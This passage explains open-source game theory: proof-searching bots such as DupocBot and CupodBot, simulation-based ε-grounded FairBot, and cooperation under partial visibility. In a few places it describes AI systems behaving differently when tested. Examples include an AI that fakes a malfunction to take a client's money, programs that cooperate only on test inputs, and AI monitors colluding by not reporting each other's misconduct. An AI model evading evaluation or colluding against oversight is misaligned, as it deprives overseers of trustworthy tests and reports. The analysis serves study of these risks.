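PrudentBot isn't always the best program to submit. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector, so it rewards the opponents that are easiest to exploit. They consider such a program unlikely to arise naturally. They also describe increasingly slow versions of FairBot, each relying on stronger assumptions about consistency. Any program in their framework that defects against constant defectors will fail to cooperate with the slowest of these.

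### Limiting the length of the proof

These programs are idealisations. A FairBot that searched through all possible proofs would run forever against a constant defector, because it would never find a proof and never run out of strings to check. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this by letting their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. It is much easier to work out what such programs would do than to run them, and the same researchers wrote software that calculates the result of any match between them.

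A program has to limit its proof search to be sure of finishing, so Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. This version is now usually called *DupocBot*, from "defect unless proof of cooperation". If k is too small, DupocBot defects even against an unconditional cooperator, because the proof of cooperation is longer than k characters.

Löb's theorem in its original form places no limit on length, so Critch had to prove a new version. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₙX for "X has a proof of at most n characters". Let f(k) be a computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of k. If the system proves that

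□₍f(k)₎ p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The theorem in this form also requires that the system can check its own proofs at a cost roughly proportional to their length.

To apply this to DupocBot, let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with itself, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The condition therefore holds, and two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough.

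The proof fits within the limit because its length grows with the logarithm of k, while the limit grows in proportion to k. The system first proves a general statement about all large k, and the length of this proof doesn't depend on k. It then applies the statement to a particular k by writing that number into the proof. The number of digits grows very slowly, so even a trillion takes only 40 binary digits.

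The two programs can have different limits on proof length. Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate with each other if both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever there is a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate. Each limit must increase with the length of the opponent's code, because reasoning about a longer program takes more text.

The result also holds when the opponent is not perfectly predictable. Critch and colleagues describe a version of the program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

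### When giving the benefit of the doubt backfires

*CupodBot* reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It therefore never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, which makes it look like the friendlier program.

Yet two CupodBots with a large enough limit on proof length defect against each other. Let p(k) now be the statement that CupodBot defects against itself. If p(k) has a short enough proof, CupodBot finds it and defects, which makes p(k) true. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

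CupodBot is easy to exploit when its limit on proof length is small. If it can read proofs of only ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well might stop cooperating once they open their records. They therefore suggest that institutions expecting to become more transparent first adopt policies closer to DupocBot's. Two such institutions could inspect each other and sign a document stating that both will cooperate. The document would work without being a contract or adding penalties, because each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows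 that the other will.

The analogy is suggestive, but the theorem doesn't establish it. An institution's policies are far less definite than a program's code, and the people in it can change their minds after signing. Barasz and colleagues had already warned that their results would not be straightforward to apply to governments and corporations.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the conjecture for a specific proof system.

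The symmetry between the two programs is not enough to prove that they make opposite moves, because the proof system might not be symmetric between cooperation and defection. If "the opponent cooperates" had a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection, one program's search could succeed while the other's failed.

Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by building the symmetry into the system. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The proof then has three steps:

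1. Exchange the two symbols everywhere in a valid proof. Every step remains valid and the length stays the same, so a statement has a proof of at most k characters exactly when its mirror image does.
2. Exchanging the two moves in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. So whatever DupocBot does against CupodBot, CupodBot does the opposite against DupocBot.
3. One program therefore cooperates while the other defects. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects.

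This holds for every limit k, not just for large ones. The table shows the row player's payoff against four opponents when k is large.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CupodBot** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all four. It also gives other players a reason to write cooperative programs that are easy to analyse, because it defects against a program whose cooperation it can't verify. CupodBot gives them a reason to write obscure code, because a player can safely defect against it with a program so complicated that CupodBot can't prove it will defect.

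### Checking the theory by machine

Even specialists can misjudge how these programs behave. Critch and colleagues also considered a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against everyone. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect. The "if" part would then be false, which makes the conditional true in formal logic, whatever the opponent does.

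To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. Who wrote a proof doesn't matter if Lean accepts it, but a reader still has to check that the definitions express what they should. There are ten of these definitions, in addition to an existing library of mathematical logic.

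The Lean version also removes Critch and colleagues' assumption that the work of verifying a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, that the work grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. This step took up 96,000 of the lines.

They then examined twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs. The outcomes of the other nine all depend on whether one program can prove that another program's search fails.

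One of the nine involves a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot itself, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, its search fails and it cooperates. The question is whether DupocBot will cooperate in return. To do so, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that the other program will cooperate, which means proving that the other program's search through proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

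Such a short proof of failure isn't always available. Consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate and the proof's conclusion false. The program therefore defects. No proof of that failure and the resulting defection can fit within k characters, because the search would have found it.

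How long a proof of failure must be is related to an open problem in logic. For each number n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n characters leads to a contradiction, but nobody knows whether it can do so in roughly n characters. If DupocBot could find the proof it needs in the match above, the answer would be yes. Both programs get 3 if that proof fits within DupocBot's length limit; otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 5 while its opponent gets 0.

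The same problem affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to carry over to programs with limited searches, given the right settings, but Critch and colleagues were less sure. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both of its tests. It defects against unconditional cooperators, as it should. But whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with another copy of itself, depends on whether a proof of failure fits within the limit. The original PrudentBot could use a stronger proof system for its second test, but a program with a limited search can only use a larger limit.

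### Could anyone run these programs?

There are too many strings to check them all in alphabetical order. Even with a two-character alphabet, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 characters. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they established their outcomes by reasoning about the programs rather than running them.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If two DupocBots check the right proof first, both will finish in a fraction of a second. DupocBots could also use the shortcuts that existing proof software uses to find proofs. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots could cooperate on an ordinary home computer, and list building such a pair as an open problem.

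This reply is convincing when programmers know roughly what kind of opponent to expect. But a stored proof works only for the programs it describes, so an unfamiliar opponent may need a different one. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and tolerance of differences between programs. The more the players rely on stored proofs, the more they have to coordinate beforehand, which is the main thing FairBot was supposed to make unnecessary.

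It is also unclear how large k has to be, because the theorem guarantees cooperation above some threshold without giving its value. A player who submits DupocBot with a limit of a million characters can be sure that it won't be exploited, but not that it will cooperate with a copy of itself.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement to look for. Other games can have several possible agreements, and the players may prefer different ones. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot offer no way to resolve the resulting bargaining problem.

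The largest gap is between these programs and modern AI systems. DupocBot is a few lines of code with an explicit rule for choosing its move. A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no one has a proof that such a model will cooperate with a given opponent. Duclaux and colleagues write that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks. They hope that research on these networks' internal computations will identify features that other agents can use to predict the networks' behaviour.

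Critch and colleagues conjecture that the results might also hold for future agents that don't write formal proofs, provided that they can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how much effort this takes. For now, DupocBot would defect against a language model no matter how reliably the model cooperated, because it would find no proof that the model would cooperate.

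## Programs that run each other before deciding

A program can also find out what another program does without proving anything, by running it.

The obvious rule is to run the opponent's program, with one's own program as its input, and copy the move it outputs. This works if only one player uses it. The other player then gets 3 for submitting a program that cooperates and 1 for submitting one that defects.

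If both players use a program that runs the other player's program before deciding, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever, so neither ever decides whether to cooperate or defect. Löb's theorem resolves a similar circularity between two FairBots, but it doesn't help programs that have to run each other to the end.

### A small chance of cooperating without looking

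Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke the circle with a random number. The resulting program, *ε-grounded FairBot*, has two instructions:

```
With probability ε, cooperate.
Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program and copy its move.
```

Suppose a program cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting move. If ε is 0.1 and two copies of this program meet, the first has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise, it runs the second, which has the same 10% chance and otherwise runs the first. The chance that this chain continues beyond k runs is (1−ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The last run in the chain cooperates, and every run above it copies that move, so the two copies always cooperate.

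A chain has 1/ε runs on average, including the original one, or ten when ε is 0.1. Each player's program starts its own chain. The two programs can have different values of ε, and one value can be 0, because the program with the positive value will eventually stop the chain.

ε-grounded FairBot responds only to what its opponent does, so extra spaces in the opponent's code or a different programming language make no difference. It can also play against a large neural network that nobody can prove anything about, as long as it can run the network.

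### How small ε has to be

Suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability p. It receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it cooperates with probability p there too. ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1−ε)p.

The two real moves are independent, because each program draws its own random numbers. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent earns 3pq + 5(1−p)q + (1−p)(1−q) on average. Substituting for q gives

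U(p) = 1 + 4ε + (3−5ε)p − (1−ε)p².

Full cooperation earns U(1) = 3 and constant defection earns U(0) = 1 + 4ε, so full cooperation earns more if ε is below 1/2. But an opponent might do better by defecting only occasionally. The graph of U bends downwards, so p = 1 is the best choice exactly when the graph is still rising or level there. The slope at p = 1 is 1 − 3ε, so full cooperation is the best reply exactly when ε is at most 1/3.

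ε-grounded FairBot deters defection only if 1−ε is at least 2/3, which is also the minimum discount factor δ that tit-for-tat needs with the same payoffs. An opponent that almost always cooperates gains 2 points from each extra defection. With probability 1−ε, ε-grounded FairBot copies a simulated defection, and the opponent loses 3 points. Deterrence therefore requires 3(1−ε) ≥ 2, just as tit-for-tat requires 3δ ≥ 2.

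In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explained how these programs resemble tit-for-tat in a repeated game. Cooperating without running the other program corresponds to the first round, when there are no earlier moves to respond to. Copying the other program's simulated move corresponds to tit-for-tat's response to the previous round.

On this account, the simulations stand in for earlier rounds, and the real move comes last. Repeated play deters defection through punishment in later rounds, whereas ε-grounded FairBot punishes defection in a simulation run before the real move. The deterrent is just as strong, because a program is as likely to defect in the simulation as in the real encounter.

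The payoffs match as well. Suppose a player cooperates with probability p in every round against tit-for-tat, and the game continues after each round with probability 1−ε. The player's expected total payoff, multiplied by ε, is exactly U(p). For example, if the player always cooperates and ε = 0.1, the total is 30 and the payoff in the program game is 3.

The correspondence covers only opponents that behave the same way in every round. A player in a repeated game can alternate between defecting and cooperating, but a program facing ε-grounded FairBot can't arrange to defect in the real game and cooperate in the simulation. If it could detect simulations, for example by checking a clock, it could do that and get a payoff of 5.

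### What a smaller ε costs

The table shows how ε affects the length of the chain and what other programs can earn.

| ε | Average runs in self-play, per player | Payoff from always defecting against it | Best payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 3.02 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3 |

Unlike DupocBot, ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. A constant defector gets 5 whenever FairBot cooperates without simulating it, which leaves FairBot with an average payoff of 1−ε. Tit-for-tat loses the same amount by cooperating in the first round. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

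With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an average of three runs is enough to make cooperation the best reply, so the amount of computation is modest. A higher temptation payoff, T, requires more runs. If T were 5.9 instead of 5, ε could be at most 1/30, and the average chain would have 30 runs.

Some chains are much longer than average. With ε = 0.01, about one in a hundred exceeds 450 runs. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, which gives the program in five lines of Python, mentions long running times as a weakness. Filan suggested that these repeated runs were wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and proposed a compiler that recognises the pattern. It could draw the chain's length directly from the right probability distribution, or detect that the programs will cooperate whatever the length.

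### Meeting programs of other designs

Proof-searching programs and simulating programs were meant to be more tolerant than CliqueBot, but that is of limited use if they can't cooperate with each other. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that they can. When DupocBot meets ε-grounded FairBot, the argument goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
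2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, either outright or by copying.
3. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot does the same.

Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced another program, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against ε-grounded FairBot, the proof doesn't require Löb's theorem because it follows directly from the opponent's two instructions.

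PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. The original requires a proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector, but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with constant defectors with probability ε, so the original defects against it. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1−ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, θ can be no higher than 0.9.

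With that change, all four programs cooperate with one another, and every pairing is an equilibrium if ε is small enough. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3 because the note uses a temptation payoff of 4, and it falls to 1/3 with a payoff of 5. CliqueBot still defects against all four, and they defect in return, except that ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates blindly.

These results assume unlimited proof searches, which PrudentBot in particular may need.

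Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld told Filan that defecting against them isn't always wise. An opponent who understands program games might choose at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploits the first risks punishment from the second. Oesterheld thought that exploiting unconditional cooperators made more sense in a tournament where many entrants had misunderstood the problem.

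It is also hard to write a simulating program that exploits them, because the program would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. But a version that defects is a different program, and the opponent may respond to it differently.

### Why simulations multiply

Oesterheld's method also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs, provided they depend only on the opponent's last move. It can't handle permanent punishment, which depends on every earlier move, or "win-stay, lose-switch", which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. A program for win-stay, lose-switch would have to simulate itself as well as its opponent, and programs that each start two simulations may never finish.

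The same thing happens with three players. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1−ε) new runs on average, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1. At that rate, there are on average about 357 runs ten levels down.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates how often such programs halt. Each run cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise starts two more runs, both of which must halt for it to halt. The probability h that a run halts therefore satisfies h = ε + (1−ε)h². If ε is below 1/2, the relevant solution is h = ε/(1−ε). With ε = 0.1, h is 1/9, so the program fails to produce a move eight times out of nine. An ε above 1/2 avoids this problem, but the programs then cooperate blindly in more than half of their runs.

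Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one other player, chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defection hurts everyone else, programs that copy the player they simulate can sustain cooperation, because it doesn't matter who defected first.

Simulating only one other player may not be enough when punishment has to target the culprit. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each give 3 points to everyone, including themselves, or keep 8. Player 1 can take 3 points from either of them and give them to the other. If player 2 defects, it gains 5 points. Player 3 can punish it by defecting too, but that costs player 2 only 3 points, so player 1 has to take another 3 to cancel the gain. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

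### Stopping at the same point

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, counts how many come before the first one below ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before 0.04, so there are two earlier rounds. The program works out what happened in them as follows:

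1. It runs every program, including itself, on the list without its first two numbers. The list now begins with 0.04, so all the programs are in the first round and move without simulating anyone.
2. It runs them all again on the list without its first number. They are now in the second round and can respond to the first.
3. It looks at the moves from both rounds and chooses its real move.

Because the programs now have a complete history, they can use any strategy for repeated games. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, they can punish permanently, and the minimum value of 1−ε falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

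Each program still starts many simulations, but most of them are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse the results, three players need only three distinct simulations per earlier round, or 27 on average when ε is 0.1. Without this reuse, the programs would halt with probability 1, but their expected running time would be infinite for small ε.

The result is a folk theorem for simulating programs. These programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach with a shared lottery, as long as each player gets more than its threat point. This goes beyond Tennenholtz's theorem, which allows only private randomisation.

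However, the players have to agree on more beforehand, namely a shared source of random numbers and, for the theorem to apply, a value of ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt but no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game.

The programs also have to be ready to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, since simulating such a player can't reliably predict what it will do. Some private choices are harmless, though. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of choosing a password, which everyone else could predict if it came from the shared list.

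### Three pirates without a shared list

Private random numbers are enough in some games. In the example with targeted punishment, each punishment lowers the defector's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the other punisher does. The two punishers therefore don't have to act at the same time, and cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates to show when this fails. The pirates have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, the defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but this stops a defector only if two pirates do it, in which case all three get 9.

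Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, so by Tennenholtz's theorem there is an equilibrium in which all three cooperate. Programs that simulate each other can also reach it if they share a list of random numbers. Without a shared list, each pirate simulates the others with its own random numbers, so two pirates may reach different conclusions about the third.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects three-quarters of the time, based on a random number that stays the same throughout a simulation. Each of the other two pirates then sees it defect either in every simulated round or in none, and so detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 that pirate 1 would get by cooperating.

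More elaborate simulations don't help. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the other programs' code only by running it, and whose halting doesn't depend on the others' moves. The random numbers determine how many levels of simulation a program starts, and a program can detect a defection only if its simulations go deeper than the defector's.

Pirate 1 can therefore defect only when its own simulations are deep. Let t be the greatest depth it reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose it defects whenever it reaches t. To deter this, pirate 2 must reach depth t+1 at least three-quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect at depth t+1, and to deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t+2 at least three-quarters of the time. This contradicts the choice of t, so universal cooperation can't be an equilibrium.

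### When only one player can simulate

Sometimes only one player needs to simulate. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has 3 points and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending them doubles them to 6, and player 2 then either keeps all 6 or returns 4.

If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the points when that run is fair (returns 4 points), player 2 does best by being greedy a quarter of the time, which averages 2.25 points compared with 2 for always being fair. But if player 1 runs the program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the points only if both runs are fair, player 2 can't do better than always being fair.

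In practice, running someone else's program may cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a case in which Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If both cooperate, each earns $25,000. But Bobble could instruct the system to fake a malfunction and take $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. If Alice can't simulate the system, she expects this and declines.

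Suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in isolation and find out what it will do. The system can't detect the test, or at least can't respond to it. In one equilibrium, Alice tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Compared with the outcome when Alice walks away, Alice is better off by $16,250 on average and Bobble by $25,000. Walking away is still an equilibrium too.

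Bobble cheats just often enough to make the test worth its price to Alice. If the price fell to $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750. She would still test five times out of six, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cheating and cooperating. If the test cost more than $20,000, it would not be worth buying and this equilibrium would disappear.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can improve the outcome for both players when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games it can benefit only one of them, or harm both if their cooperation depends on privacy. The simulator can even lose from it, as in this game, where the row player can simulate the column player at no cost:

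| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. If the row player always simulates, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will respond with Up. The row player then gets only 1.

These results assume that a player who learns the other's move always chooses the reply with the highest payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that reply is to defect, so advance knowledge alone would leave each player with a payoff of 1. ε-grounded FairBot can sustain cooperation because its owner has committed it to copying a cooperative move, even though defecting would then yield 5 instead of 3.

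## Programs that see only part of each other

The programs described so far can read or run their opponent's entire code, but rivals rarely have that much access. A company may let outsiders query its AI model without publishing the numbers that determine its behaviour, and two firms may know only that they bought their software from the same supplier. Partial access can be enough for cooperation, but only if what each player sees depends on how the other's program will behave.

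### Intentions that may leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two large firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak in time for the other firm to react.

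Suppose a firm thinks that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. It expects r − εp from suing and 0 if neither sues, so it prefers to cooperate if εp is greater than r. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting has an expected payoff of 5(1−ε) + ε, or 5 − 4ε, where ε is the probability that the plan to defect leaks. Mutual cooperation yields 3, so cooperating is at least as good if ε is 1/2 or more. Compared with cooperating, a defector gains 2 points if the plan stays secret and loses 2 if it leaks. For the same reason, permanent punishment can sustain cooperation in a repeated game only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

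These players don't submit programs or know each other's plans. Each only needs a belief about how the other would react, so the theory rules out a strategy only if its highest possible payoff is below the lowest possible payoff of some other strategy. Cooperation could earn 3 and defection might earn only 1, so the theory allows cooperation. It also allows defection. The players' choices depend on their beliefs, which may be wrong.

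### Beliefs instead of code

Duclaux and colleagues apply partial visibility to programs that players choose from a fixed, finite list. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a probability for every program on the list, representing its information about the opponent. These probabilities depend on which program the opponent submitted. If they always identify that program correctly, the result is an ordinary program game. If they are the same for every opponent, they provide no information and the game is equivalent to the base game.

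In this model, a program that is unsure which program it faces adds up the probabilities of all the programs it would cooperate with if it could identify them. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution.

Suppose DupocBot assigns a 50% probability to facing another DupocBot, 30% to facing an unconditional cooperator and 20% to facing a constant defector. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 80%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. With a caution of 0.8, it gets 0 if the opponent turns out to be the constant defector, so partial visibility removes its guarantee against exploitation.

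### Changes that the opponent cannot see

Whether a player can change its program's behaviour without changing what the opponent sees matters more than how much the program reveals. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it has submitted, any belief that program receives and any move, the player could substitute a program that makes that move and looks the same to the opponent.

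They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes that survive are the base game's own equilibria. (The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player randomises.) The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and player 2's program makes some move b.
2. Player 1 works out which move pays best against b. By assumption, some program makes that move here and looks the same to player 2's program as the one player 1 submitted.
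3. If player 1 switches to that program, player 2's program receives the same input as before and still plays b.
4. Because the programs are in equilibrium, this switch can't raise player 1's payoff. Player 1's original move must therefore already have been the best reply to b.
5. The same argument applies to player 2. Each move is a best reply to the other, so the two moves are an equilibrium of the base game.

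Conversely, any such equilibrium of the base game survives, because the players can submit programs that always make those moves.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only remaining outcome. Even one player who can deviate undetected is enough to prevent cooperation. By the first four steps of the argument, that player defects, so the other can get 1 by always defecting instead of 0 by cooperating.

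The theorem can apply even when players see most of each other's code. If a player publishes its whole program except for a last line that can reverse its move, the opponent learns nothing about what the program will do. The opponent also learns nothing if the player can display one program and run another.

Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, where player 2 can't read player 1's program but can observe how it responds to a set of test inputs. Player 1 can then submit a program that cooperates on every test input and defects on all others. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the real encounter from a test. The same problem arises with AI systems that can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

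### Eight programs with full visibility

To find out how much visibility cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs. They began with full visibility.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Always cooperate |
| **DefectBot** | Always defect |
| **TitForTatBot** | Do whatever the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | Do the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
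| **OBot** | Cooperate if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **EBot** | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its move |
| **DupocBot** | Cooperate only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates |
| **CupodBot** | Defect only after finding a proof that the opponent defects |

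A player received 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector. The outcomes of all the pairings form an eight-by-eight table, which is itself an ordinary game in which each player picks a program or randomises among several. Software then listed the equilibria exactly. There are 21 basic ones, and every other equilibrium is a mixture of these.

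In 16 of the 21, both players always cooperate, and in four they always defect. In the remaining one, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. They both cooperate in 11 out of 18 encounters and average 1.5 points.

Every fully cooperative equilibrium requires DupocBot. In one, each player submits CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and DupocBot one-third. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as from cooperating. If DupocBot's share were any smaller, switching would earn more than cooperating. If the players also use TitForTatBot, DupocBot's share can fall to one-ninth, but no lower.

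A list of equilibria doesn't show which one players will reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution in which members of a large population meet at random. A program's share of the population grows if the program earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived in 955.

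Mutual defection is an equilibrium here, but it isn't stable. A few DupocBots in a population of DefectBots gain when they meet each other and lose nothing to the defectors, so their share grows, as it does for copies of Howard's MIRROR.

### The same programs with less visibility

In the experiments with partial visibility, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a belief about which program it faced. The belief was centred on the real opponent and gave less probability to programs that differed more from it. They measured difference in two ways. The behavioural measure is the number of the eight opponents that two programs treat differently. The syntactic measure is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

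They then varied how tightly the beliefs concentrated on the real opponent. Their transparency level t is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At t = 0.48, about as much uncertainty remains as if the opponent were equally likely to be any of three programs.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency (t) increased. With the behavioural measure and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every sampled population reached it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

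| Caution (α) | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout, but no sampled population ended there once transparency reached the threshold. Below the threshold, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of low transparency, all with the behavioural measure, where populations cycled among four programs and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

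More cautious programs need more visibility to cooperate, and fully cautious ones need full transparency. Below full transparency, their beliefs give every program on the list at least a small probability, including DefectBot, so a program with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it would cooperate with all eight.

The exact thresholds also depend on the rule the programs follow. At any transparency above 0, each of the eight opponents produces a different belief, so a program that took into account how the beliefs were formed could identify its opponent exactly. These programs only add up probabilities, so the thresholds measure how much visibility this simple rule needs, and a cleverer rule might need less.

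The list of programs also affects cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-visibility experiment with lists of seven, ten and twelve programs. Every sampled population reached full cooperation with the lists of seven and twelve, but only 97.5% did with the list of ten. The list of ten included a program that defects against DupocBot but cooperates with almost every other program, even DefectBot, so its presence helped defectors and hurt DupocBot.

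A bigger uncertainty comes from DupocBot's matches against DBot and EBot, whose outcomes depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. The results above assume that DupocBot fails to find the proofs it needs and defects. If it finds them, 95.9% of sampled populations still reach full cooperation under full visibility. With partial visibility, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and return as transparency increases. The conclusion that high visibility favours cooperation is therefore much more reliable than any particular threshold.

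More cooperation between programs is not always desirable, because it can be collusion from a third party's standpoint. For example, two AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct could cooperate by not reporting it.

### A single number for similarity

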